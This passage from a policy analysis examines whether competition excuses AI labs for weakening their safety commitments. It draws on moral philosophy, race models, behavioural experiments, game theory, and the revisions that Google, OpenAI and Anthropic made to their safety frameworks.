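The fourth premise is probably right that some departures from principle are unavoidable, because frontier models cost so much. Amodei made that case to his staff about investment from the Gulf. But Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that fewer departures are unavoidable than a company under pressure will believe. Zarkesh credits it with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work, and it is still among the leaders. As an employee, he was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind. A defender may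 reply that a company can make one sacrifice because it avoided another. That reply is reasonable, but it means the company was choosing among its principles, and the fourth premise was supposed to show that it had no choice.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers debated replaceability long before AI companies did. In *Against Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. When George says he opposes such weapons, the colleague replies that the laboratory will continue without him and the job will go to a chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

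Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, George should accept the job because his family gains an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted this answer. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, which *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of lecture notes, explains as holding people responsible for what others do. On that view, George must give up a conviction central to his life whenever somebody worse applies for the same job. Williams thought nobody could reason this way and keep their integrity, by which he meant living by the commitments that make a life one's own.

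George's case shows that "someone worse would do it" doesn't settle whether a person should do it, because that person can have good reason not to be the one who does. This applies most directly to individuals. An engineer is in George's position if they believe nobody should build superintelligence but take a job building it because a more eager engineer would otherwise be hired. The case applies less well to Amodei, who expects AI to cure diseases and never thought it wrong to build, so integrity gives him no reason to refuse.

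The case also makes AI companies look better than the facts do. The laboratory has the same number of chemists whether George or his rival fills the vacancy, whereas a new AI company brings additional researchers, computers and investment into the field and gives the existing labs another competitor to worry about.

George can also do good by working slowly, since he would still keep his job. The utilitarian case for accepting it rests on this lack of zeal. If the third premise is true, an AI company cannot do the same, because it loses influence when it falls behind. If George had to produce more weapons than the keen chemist to keep his job, his scruples would not reduce the number of weapons, although he might still store them more safely. Defenders of a careful lab have to argue for a similar safety benefit.

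A utilitarian can also count remote effects, including the precedent that George sets for others. Precedent matters more for a frontier developer than for a single chemist, whose choice hardly anyone would notice. Thousands of engineers, investors and officials notice what the developer does, and they may copy its safety practices or conclude that people who fear AI should build it.

### Glover's bandits

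Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He observed that most people don't take "if I don't do it, someone else will" very seriously once they consider the cases it would excuse. But anyone who judges acts wholly or mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to refute. He treated it as one of a family of arguments that a single person's act is too insignificant to matter.

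In Glover's best-known example, a hundred villagers are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred baked beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bowl. The bandits later feel guilty, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should divide the harm among those who cause it and count each share, even a share too small for anyone to notice. He called this the principle of divisibility.

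Suppose ten labs each bring forward the arrival of a dangerous system by one month. No forecaster could detect any one lab's contribution, and each lab could truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change little. But together they have removed ten months in which researchers might have made the system safe, and on Glover's principle each lab is responsible for one of those months.

This answers a company that calls itself one of many, but not one that claims to be replaceable, because if another lab would have supplied the same month, withdrawing saves nothing. A critic can answer that claim with another of Glover's ideas, the spiral. An act that seems to make no difference may change what other people do, which changes what still others do. For example, an investor may respond to one lab's entry by funding a rival, and a government that sees the rival's progress may decide that it can't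 wait. Refusals can spread too. Glover thought that people who act independently make it easier for others to resist social pressure. The replaceability argument also misleads people when many of them follow it at once, because if every cautious researcher takes the job that a reckless one would otherwise get, cautious researchers will staff much of the race.

Glover also considered fairness. He wrote that someone who stops pushing a broken-down car makes the others push harder, whereas someone who does not vote places no extra burden on anyone. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), another set of lecture notes, objects that failing to do one's part can be unfair even when nobody else has to work harder. A lab that skips its safety tests while its rivals run theirs takes an unfair advantage, even if its model turns out to be harmless.

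A consequentialist can still object that George avoids doing harm himself but leaves the victims to the keener chemist. The objection is strong when the replacement is certain and would do all of the harm. In AI, a replacement is often likely, but the dispute is over whether it would have come as soon or with as much funding.

### Whether business has its own rules

Some defenders of hard competition do not claim to reduce any harm. Albert Carr argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968 that "ethics of business are game ethics, different from the ethics of religion". In the extracts collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he compares business to poker, in which a player may properly bluff a friend out of the winnings. Nobody considers that player a liar, and Carr thought most bluffing in business was no different. A lab that conceals its release date from a competitor, or pretends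 to a chip supplier that it has another offer, is bluffing in this sense.

Carr also made the factual claim that people who refuse to play this way put themselves at a serious disadvantage. *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, a teaching outline, notes that survival and success in business are very different. This distinction bears on the fourth premise because a company that loses its place at the front may survive for decades, so a company defending that place is protecting its success rather than its survival.

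Unlike poker players, people whose jobs, data or safety depend on an AI system have not agreed to Carr's rules and cannot leave the game.

Joseph Heath's *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007) gives a more careful account of the same idea, though it does not discuss Carr. Heath agrees that competition exempts people from parts of everyday morality. A petrol station owner who cuts prices need not consider how the owner across the street will feel. Society permits this because outsiders benefit. Buyers pay less, and prices show everyone what is scarce. The exemption therefore covers only conduct that produces such benefits.

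Heath explains the limit with an example from sport. When one runner trains harder or takes steroids, the others have to follow. Training usually improves health and gives spectators a better race, while steroids damage the runners. Competition can also force businesses into harmful practices. In 1994 Hungarian manufacturers were grinding old lead paint into paprika to improve its colour, and rivals had to do the same or lose sales, until the authorities ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

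He derives five rules for companies:

- Do not exploit market failures, such as costs that fall on outsiders or facts that customers cannot discover.
- Do not cheat, even where nobody enforces the law.
- Do not search the rules for loopholes.
- Do not copy a rival who plays dirty.
- Do not oppose new rules that would correct a market failure.

Price cuts, better products and hard bargaining pass this test. An early release fails it if the company gains customers by skipping safety checks and shifting the danger to strangers instead of reducing it. The fifth rule covers lobbying against safety laws that would prevent this. Heath's view would also allow labs to agree on safety limits. He opposes cartels because they keep prices artificially high, which a pact among athletes not to use steroids does not do.

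Heath distinguishes between justifying an act, which means showing that it was right, and excusing it, which means admitting that it was wrong but asking for less blame. The replaceability argument blurs this distinction. A rival's misconduct can at most excuse a company for doing the same, but never justify it. Heath concedes that his rules are so demanding that competition would probably prevent any corporation from following all of them in the near term.

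Heath also uses the phrase "race to the top" but explains it differently from Amodei. In his view, healthy competition depends on rules that prevent harmful strategies, not on the competitors' good intentions. If he is right, adding a well-meaning competitor to a badly regulated race is a weak remedy.

His comparison with sport also has a weakness. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that harms people risk voluntarily, as a boxer does, differ in kind from harms they risk involuntarily. Most of the people AI companies endanger are not competitors or even customers, so this objection makes the companies' position harder to defend.

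### Dirty hands

A company might accept all of this and say that it did wrong because the alternative was worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* traces this idea to Machiavelli and credits its modern form largely to Michael Walzer. Walzer (1973) argued in *Political Action* that an act can be the right thing to do and still leave the person who does it guilty of a moral wrong.

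One of Walzer's examples is a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. His supporters want him in particular to make the deal because he has scruples about it. In a second example, a new leader who believes that torture is always wrong orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings. In Walzer's view, the leader has committed a crime even if his order saves lives, and the rule against torture still stands.

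Walzer then asked what such a person owes. He distrusted the leader who suffers visibly for his decisions, because that leader "himself fixes the price he pays". He preferred the model of civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and accept the punishment. On this model, someone with dirty hands has committed a definite crime and should receive a definite penalty. Walzer also mentioned Robert Nozick's suggestion that a person who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations.

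On this view, the replaceability argument could be correct without absolving the company. A lab that had to use writers' books without permission to stay at the front would still owe the writers something, and one that had to expose the public to danger would owe the public an account of the danger and some control over it. Anthropic has admitted that a wiser civilisation would develop AI differently and has accepted full responsibility. This comes close to what Walzer asks of a politician, though he would also ask what the penalty is and who sets it.

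Walzer thought that no authority existed to punish politicians for this kind of wrong. Companies are easier to hold accountable, because courts can order them to pay damages and legislatures can restrict them. But no company could pay for the harm that AI executives themselves describe as possible, and the people it owed might not be alive to collect.

The comparison with politicians is also too generous to the executives. Walzer's candidate acts on behalf of voters, who can remove him. Nobody elected the head of an AI company to take risks on humanity's behalf. Walzer added that most people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things, although good people sometimes have reasons to give up that right. The founders of AI labs chose their positions knowing what the competition was like, so it is harder for them to claim later that it left them no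 choice.

### Soares and the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, questioned this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He summarised the excuse he hears from AI companies, which is that they cannot stop AI development but can race more safely than their competitors. He asked whether this makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He wrote that he had no confident answer.

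He was confident that whoever takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances". This is a shrewd reply to the replaceability argument because it grants the first premise for the sake of discussion. A company that says it races only because the race cannot be stopped implies that the race is regrettable, so it ought to work harder than anyone to make stopping possible, including by supporting rules that would make it lose its lead. If it does not, outsiders have reason to doubt that it is racing out of necessity.

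Soares does not think Anthropic meets this standard, partly because he thinks it lacks candour. When the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Soares says, Amodei turned to whether Coxon's resignation was mainly about Anthropic. People who do not know how large the danger is will not demand that anyone reduce it. Amodei had been plainer in June, when he gave Emily Chang his estimate of the chance of civilisational collapse.

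Amodei would dispute the description of the circumstances. He holds that the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that the right choices can make it very small. On that view, a careful company is already changing the circumstances when it develops safeguards that others adopt. He has also proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic too. Under Soares's standard, these attempts to change the race from within count in his favour.

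The two men differ over what needs to change. Soares objects to companies racing towards superintelligence at all. Amodei fears a careless race, or one that an authoritarian state wins, and would not want a complete halt even if he could arrange one. The factual question underlying their disagreement is how low the most careful builder can bring the risk. If that builder can bring it close to zero, it matters a great deal who builds. If even the best lab would leave a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, replacing a worse builder with a better one still leaves a danger that nobody would accept from an airline, and changing the circumstances becomes the more urgent task. Amodei gives some support to Soares here, since he thinks it matters how societies govern AI as well as how developers build it.

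Zarkesh worries that the replaceability argument itself gets in the way of an agreement to slow down. Any such agreement will contain ambiguities, so each lab will have to trust the others to respect its spirit, which is hard for a company that justifies its existence by distrusting them. He notes that OpenAI decided to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text, with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. These figures are among the most closely guarded in the industry. He calls the decision an olive branch and hopes that the measure could become the basis for a shared limit on the pace of development. He also admits that it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may favour it out of self-interest. Anthropic could therefore have sound reasons to reject it, but Zarkesh doubts that the company could easily separate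 those reasons from its interest in staying ahead.

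## Does competition weaken ethical conduct?

Amodei and Zarkesh disagree about what Anthropic has done to the AI race, but both assume that rivalry pushes developers to take less care. Zuckerberg doubts this because he expects customers to abandon a careless company. Researchers have studied the question with mathematical models of how rivals would act if they followed their incentives, and with experiments on volunteers. Hardly anyone has measured how rivalry changes safety work inside an AI company, so most of the evidence is indirect.

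### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model has three quantities and one rule:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI.
- **Safety level (s)** runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, total safety. It is also the probability that the winning team's AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster.
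- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing to another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.
- **The winner** is the team with the highest c − s. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer of them.

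Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader chooses a safety level s. If the second team lets it win, the second team can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that success is worth to a loser. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. It will therefore stay behind as long as

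s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader gains nothing from taking unnecessary risk, so it chooses the highest safety level that does not tempt the other team to overtake. That level is Δ/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | 60% |
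| 1 | 0.2 ÷ 1 = 0.2 | 80% |

If the leader in the first row chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team would overtake, because its expected payoff would be nearly 0.4 from overtaking and 0.3 from staying behind. At a safety level of 0.4, both choices have an expected payoff of 0.2, so the second team has no reason to overtake.

The more capable team wins in both rows. It would prefer to be safe, but it accepts a 60% or 80% chance of disaster because a more careful policy would let a team that takes even fewer precautions win. This can happen even if neither team is greedy or foolish. The formula resembles Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, but it includes a second way to improve safety, since halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead.

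Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely, because the capability gap between the best two tends to shrink. Suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the chances are 50% and 80%.

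It is safer for teams not to know how close their rivals are, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. This is a drawback of OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity losses, which Zarkesh welcomes, because until the labs agree on a limit, they can also use the figures to see how close the others are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

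### What the model leaves out

Nobody has measured enmity or placed real labs on the model's scale of capability, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues mention that a fuller version could include vague information about capabilities, different enmities between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds some of these features. It models the race as a series of few or many development steps, in which developers who ignore safety have lower costs and move faster.

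The model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, which is a more serious omission for AI companies. In the model, precautions only slow a team down. If Zuckerberg is right about customers, some precautions also help a company win, and the model is wrong about those. The model best fits precautions that protect outsiders, such as tests for whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. It also assumes that one winner takes the whole prize, whereas several AI companies now sell competing products.

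*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains why, in the model, firms may keep racing even after the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative. A company that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it has reason to stay in and hope to win. An executive could therefore warn sincerely about AI while spending billions on it, and could want rules for the whole industry because they would relieve the pressure on his own firm.

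The two models differ on what happens when one company becomes more careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that is more careful than its lead allows loses the race. Anthropic has expressed the same worry, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, writing that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is". In the 2026 model, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slower gives its competitors a reason to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This supports part of Amodei's "race to the top" argument, but only if the commitment is credible. A safety framework that the company can rewrite at will would not be a credible commitment.

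Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in this model, giving firms more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a certain point. In a market with few companies, extra computing power can improve safety because the firms have enough for both speed and care. Limits on chips, which many people propose to slow the race, could therefore make such a market less safe.

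### Mice, markets and moral behaviour

Experiments can test the modelling assumption that people follow their incentives. In "Morals and Markets" (*Science*, 2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech gave several hundred people a choice between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. Participants read in the instructions, quoted in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" and that the mouse was young, healthy and likely to live for about two years.

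In an experiment by Falk and Szech, participants decided whether to have a mouse killed for money, either alone, by bargaining with one partner, or by trading in a larger market. Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013) reproduces the abstract, which reports that willingness to kill the mouse was "substantially higher" in both markets than among people deciding alone. The price of a mouse's life fell steeply in the larger market. Falk and Szech found no comparable gap for goods without moral significance, and concluded that markets erode moral values.

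Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called that conclusion unfounded and argued that the same results should be interpreted in the opposite way. A simpler reason for caution in applying the experiment to AI companies is that even in a market with one buyer and one seller, where no sellers compete, people were more willing to kill the mouse than people deciding alone. Something else about trading must have produced that difference, perhaps that two people share the blame or that haggling draws attention to the price. The larger market is closer to an industry because a seller there can think that another seller will make the deal anyway, which is the replaceability argument again.

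Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition itself affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 participants, about 400 for each. Every design compared a group that competed with a group that did not. In one, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving, so they could gain by lying. Those in the competitive group got another £0.70 if they reported more than a randomly chosen opponent. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity. In the competitive group, the best of 25 at the slider task got a £10 bonus.

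Competition made behaviour slightly worse, with an average effect of −0.086 in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the competitive group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Huber and colleagues did not find even suggestive evidence of harm in the half of the designs that the teams rated highest for quality.

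The results also varied far more between designs than chance would explain. Under one method of analysis, eight designs showed at least suggestive evidence that competition harmed moral behaviour, two showed such evidence that it helped, and the other 35 showed neither. Huber and colleagues calculated that a randomly chosen design could plausibly produce an effect anywhere from −0.48, a sizeable harm, to +0.31, a moderate benefit.

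This variation explains much of why the average effect in Huber and colleagues' studies is so much smaller than the effect in the mouse experiment. Falk and Szech used a single design, and a striking result from one design may be much larger than most other designs would produce. Striking results also get more attention from journals and readers, whereas Huber and colleagues fixed their analysis in advance and reported all 45 designs. Falk and Szech also compared trading with deciding alone, with a mouse's life at stake, while the online studies compared competing with not competing and mostly involved small sums and small lies. Neither result refutes the other, but the online studies are much better evidence about competition in general.

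These experiments can't settle what AI companies will do. Volunteers competed against strangers for a few minutes and a few pounds. A company has lawyers, a reputation and employees who may resign, all of which might restrain it, but it also has billions of dollars at stake, which might have the opposite effect. The designs most relevant to the AI race are the 26 of 45 in which behaving badly improved a person's chance of winning, just as skipping safety tests might help a lab. Huber and colleagues found no clear evidence that competition had a larger effect in these designs, but they had too few designs of each type to rule it out.

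### A race game with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simulated an AI race in a more recent experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one in five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

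Unsafe choices carried a risk that the winner would lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn about 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points at the 10% maximum but only 7 at the 90% maximum.

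Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and participants often chose Unsafe even at 90%. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was imitation. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

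The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had previously played Safe, but this result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

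The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a careless AI company endangers other people. If anything, that should make a company more willing to take risks than these players were. The imitation pattern fits both of Amodei's races, since a Safe choice by one player also made a Safe choice by the other more likely.

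### How competition can spread a practice without changing anyone's morals

Experiments with individuals do not capture how competition can change conduct across a whole industry. *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) treats ethical conduct as something that business owners value and pay for, and buy less of when they are poorer. If one shoemaker cuts its prices by hiring children, who cost less than adults, a rival who refuses to hire children earns less. The rival must follow, close, or accept the smaller income. With a smaller income, even a decent owner becomes less willing to pay extra to employ only adults, so child labor can spread without any owner becoming greedier.

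The argument applies to practices that cut costs or raise revenue, and Shleifer uses two types of bribery to show this limit. If an official takes a bribe to reduce a company's taxes, the company can undercut honest competitors, and the practice spreads. If an official demands a bribe for a permit the company was already entitled to, the bribe raises its costs and the company has a reason to complain. The effect of competition on an AI lab therefore depends on which ethical norms are expensive to follow. Using books without paying for them and shortening tests both save money or time. Deceiving business customers about security may cost more than it saves once they find out.

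Competition for investors can have the same effect. Shleifer argues that during the late-1990s technology bubble, companies exaggerated their earnings partly because a high share price gave them cheaper capital, and some young firms might not have survived without that capital. AI developers need far more outside capital than those firms did. If his argument applies to them, they face pressure to exaggerate what their models can do, or to play down dangers that might alarm shareholders, even if their executives dislike doing so.

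Shleifer is pessimistic about appeals to conscience, which he thinks work best on companies with comfortable profits. Nike can afford to respond to a protest about child labour because people pay extra for its brand, an advantage that an unknown subcontractor lacks. The leading AI labs fall between the two because they have well-known brands but depend on outside capital for their spending plans. Anthropic could afford to cut off access to its models in China, but a lab with less money might not have been able to.

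He nevertheless concludes that competition probably improves conduct in the long run. It drives invention and growth, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical behaviour, through what people buy and through governments that can enforce the law. Wealth may also change what people consider ethical, making them less tribal. Child labour fits this account well, because a country can tolerate it while poor and ban it later. The argument is weaker for the dangers that AI executives describe. A society can't use its later wealth to undo a catastrophe, so it would have to pay for safety before it grew rich.

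Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the general claim that competition erodes ethics. In their model, fierce competition leaves the standards of profitable suppliers unchanged, provided that those suppliers judge their acts by the consequences. Fiercer competition lets an ethical lapse attract more customers, but it also reduces the profit on each one, so the temptation need not grow. An AI race may differ if the winner gets an enormous prize that does not shrink as more rivals enter.

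Dewatripont and Tirole make an exception for suppliers with unusually high standards and for non-profits, which may need protection because competition could lower their standards. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic says it holds back for reasons its rivals don't share, so the exception may cover the companies that have talked most about ethics.

The effect of competition also depends on the type of misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) finds that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if newcomers lead firms to specialise, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. Frontier AI has little of either protection. A few large companies sell similar models, and it is harder to feel strongly about a slightly higher chance of a future accident than about child labour.

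### When rivals might slow down together

If competition weakens standards, rivals could try to agree on a limit. The research organisation RAND has published two game-theory papers on when such an agreement might hold. The players in both papers are countries rather than companies, but the incentives are similar.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give each of two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gains more than the second, and acceleration makes the resulting AGI more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. A country that accelerates alone always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost from the added danger. One country's expected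 results are then:

| What the two countries do | Danger costs each 2 | Danger costs each 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 7 |
| It accelerates alone | 8 | 5 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 2 | −1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 2 |

When the danger is set at 2, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both accelerate and get 5, although both would have got 7 by showing restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. When the danger is set at 5, a country that expects restraint does better by showing restraint too, so an agreement can sustain itself. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because it gets 2 instead of −1. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable if rivals think the danger outweighs the advantage of being first, but that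 fear of each other can still keep them racing.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the rivalry between the United States and China as a game and finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but that the two countries' incentives lead them to sabotage each other. The prospect of decisive new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make this worse. So does playing the game repeatedly, even though repetition often helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. The outlook improves when Root includes dangers that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control, which could create conditions for a deal to stop the most dangerous technology from spreading.

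Other writers think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing exaggerate what the winner would gain and overlook how one side's acceleration provokes the other's. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, consider mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries. These writers believe the right-hand column of the table describes the world, while supporters of racing believe the left-hand column does. The mathematics alone doesn't show who is right, because that depends on how dangerous hurried AI is and how much the winner would keep.

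The size of the lead may also matter. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the trailing country gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the bargain because it benefits from doing so. If the rewards of supremacy are high, however, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

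Companies have an advantage over countries because a government can enforce an agreement between them, if competition law permits one. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

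The signatories have experienced the pressure themselves, but people who work in a race also have a reason to believe that they could not have stopped it. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow their own progress at any time. Anthropic and Meta have reported short delays, as the race model would predict for companies with a modest lead or modest enmity.

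## Which safety promises have AI developers kept, weakened or dropped?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each rewritten a public safety promise since the start of 2025, and each mentioned competitors or a global race when doing so. Competition may have forced these changes, or it may have given the companies a respectable reason for changes they wanted anyway. Timing helps distinguish these explanations, because a change caused by competition should follow a rival's move or the threat of lost business. It also matters whether keeping the promise would have cost the company money without any rivals, since even a monopolist loses money by holding back a finished product.

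| | Earlier wording | Later wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI Principles | 2018: no weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: no list of excluded uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law | Democracies should lead a global competition in AI |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023: no release of a model whose risk stays above "medium" after safeguards | April 2025: OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | A rival's release would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |
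| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023 to 2025: no training or release of models capable of catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | February 2026: a few safeguards whatever rivals do, and stricter ones as recommendations to the whole industry | A lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace |

### Google's weapons pledge and OpenAI's exception

In 2018, Google pledged not to pursue weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury". The pledge followed protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Manyika and Hassabis (2025) announced the pledge's removal in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, a post on Google's blog. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead in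 AI.

That argument is about countries, and it doesn't explain why Google needed to drop this particular promise. Google had stayed among the leading AI developers for more than six years with the pledge in force, though the pledge may have kept it from defence work. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military use from its usage policies in January 2024, and Meta and Anthropic both opened their models to American defence agencies that November. Google changed its principles three months later. The timing fits a contest between companies for defence contracts, which Google did not mention in its announcement.

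*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions on OpenAI's exception. OpenAI says it will loosen a requirement only after confirming that the risks have changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The company also says it will keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

The third condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a rival has already released a model that helps people make a dangerous virus. A second model with the same ability adds less danger than the first did, so OpenAI could judge the increase small and release its own. A third lab could then reason the same way about both models. The fourth condition slows this process because each lab must have stronger safeguards than the one before it, but it sets no minimum. The second condition is the most useful to outsiders,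 who would at least learn that OpenAI had used the exception.

OpenAI was preparing for competition here rather than reacting to a particular release, and Anthropic had done the same six months earlier. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, a footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe. From October 2024, the footnote allowed them if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the US government to act.

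### Anthropic's promise to pause

The main text of the same policy was worded much more firmly. It matched dangerous abilities with safeguards in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause if a model reached the next tier before the safeguards were ready. The company called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Many readers took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

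Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It also shifted the burden of proof from those who want to proceed to those who want to wait. For example, under the old policy Anthropic was on course to have to protect against theft by a foreign state's best hackers, and could have lowered that standard only by pointing to a competitor that lacked such protection. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower standard and adopts the higher one if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

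Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had little traction in Washington.
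- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible".

The company blamed rivals more directly in other statements. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement to Business Insider that cites "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

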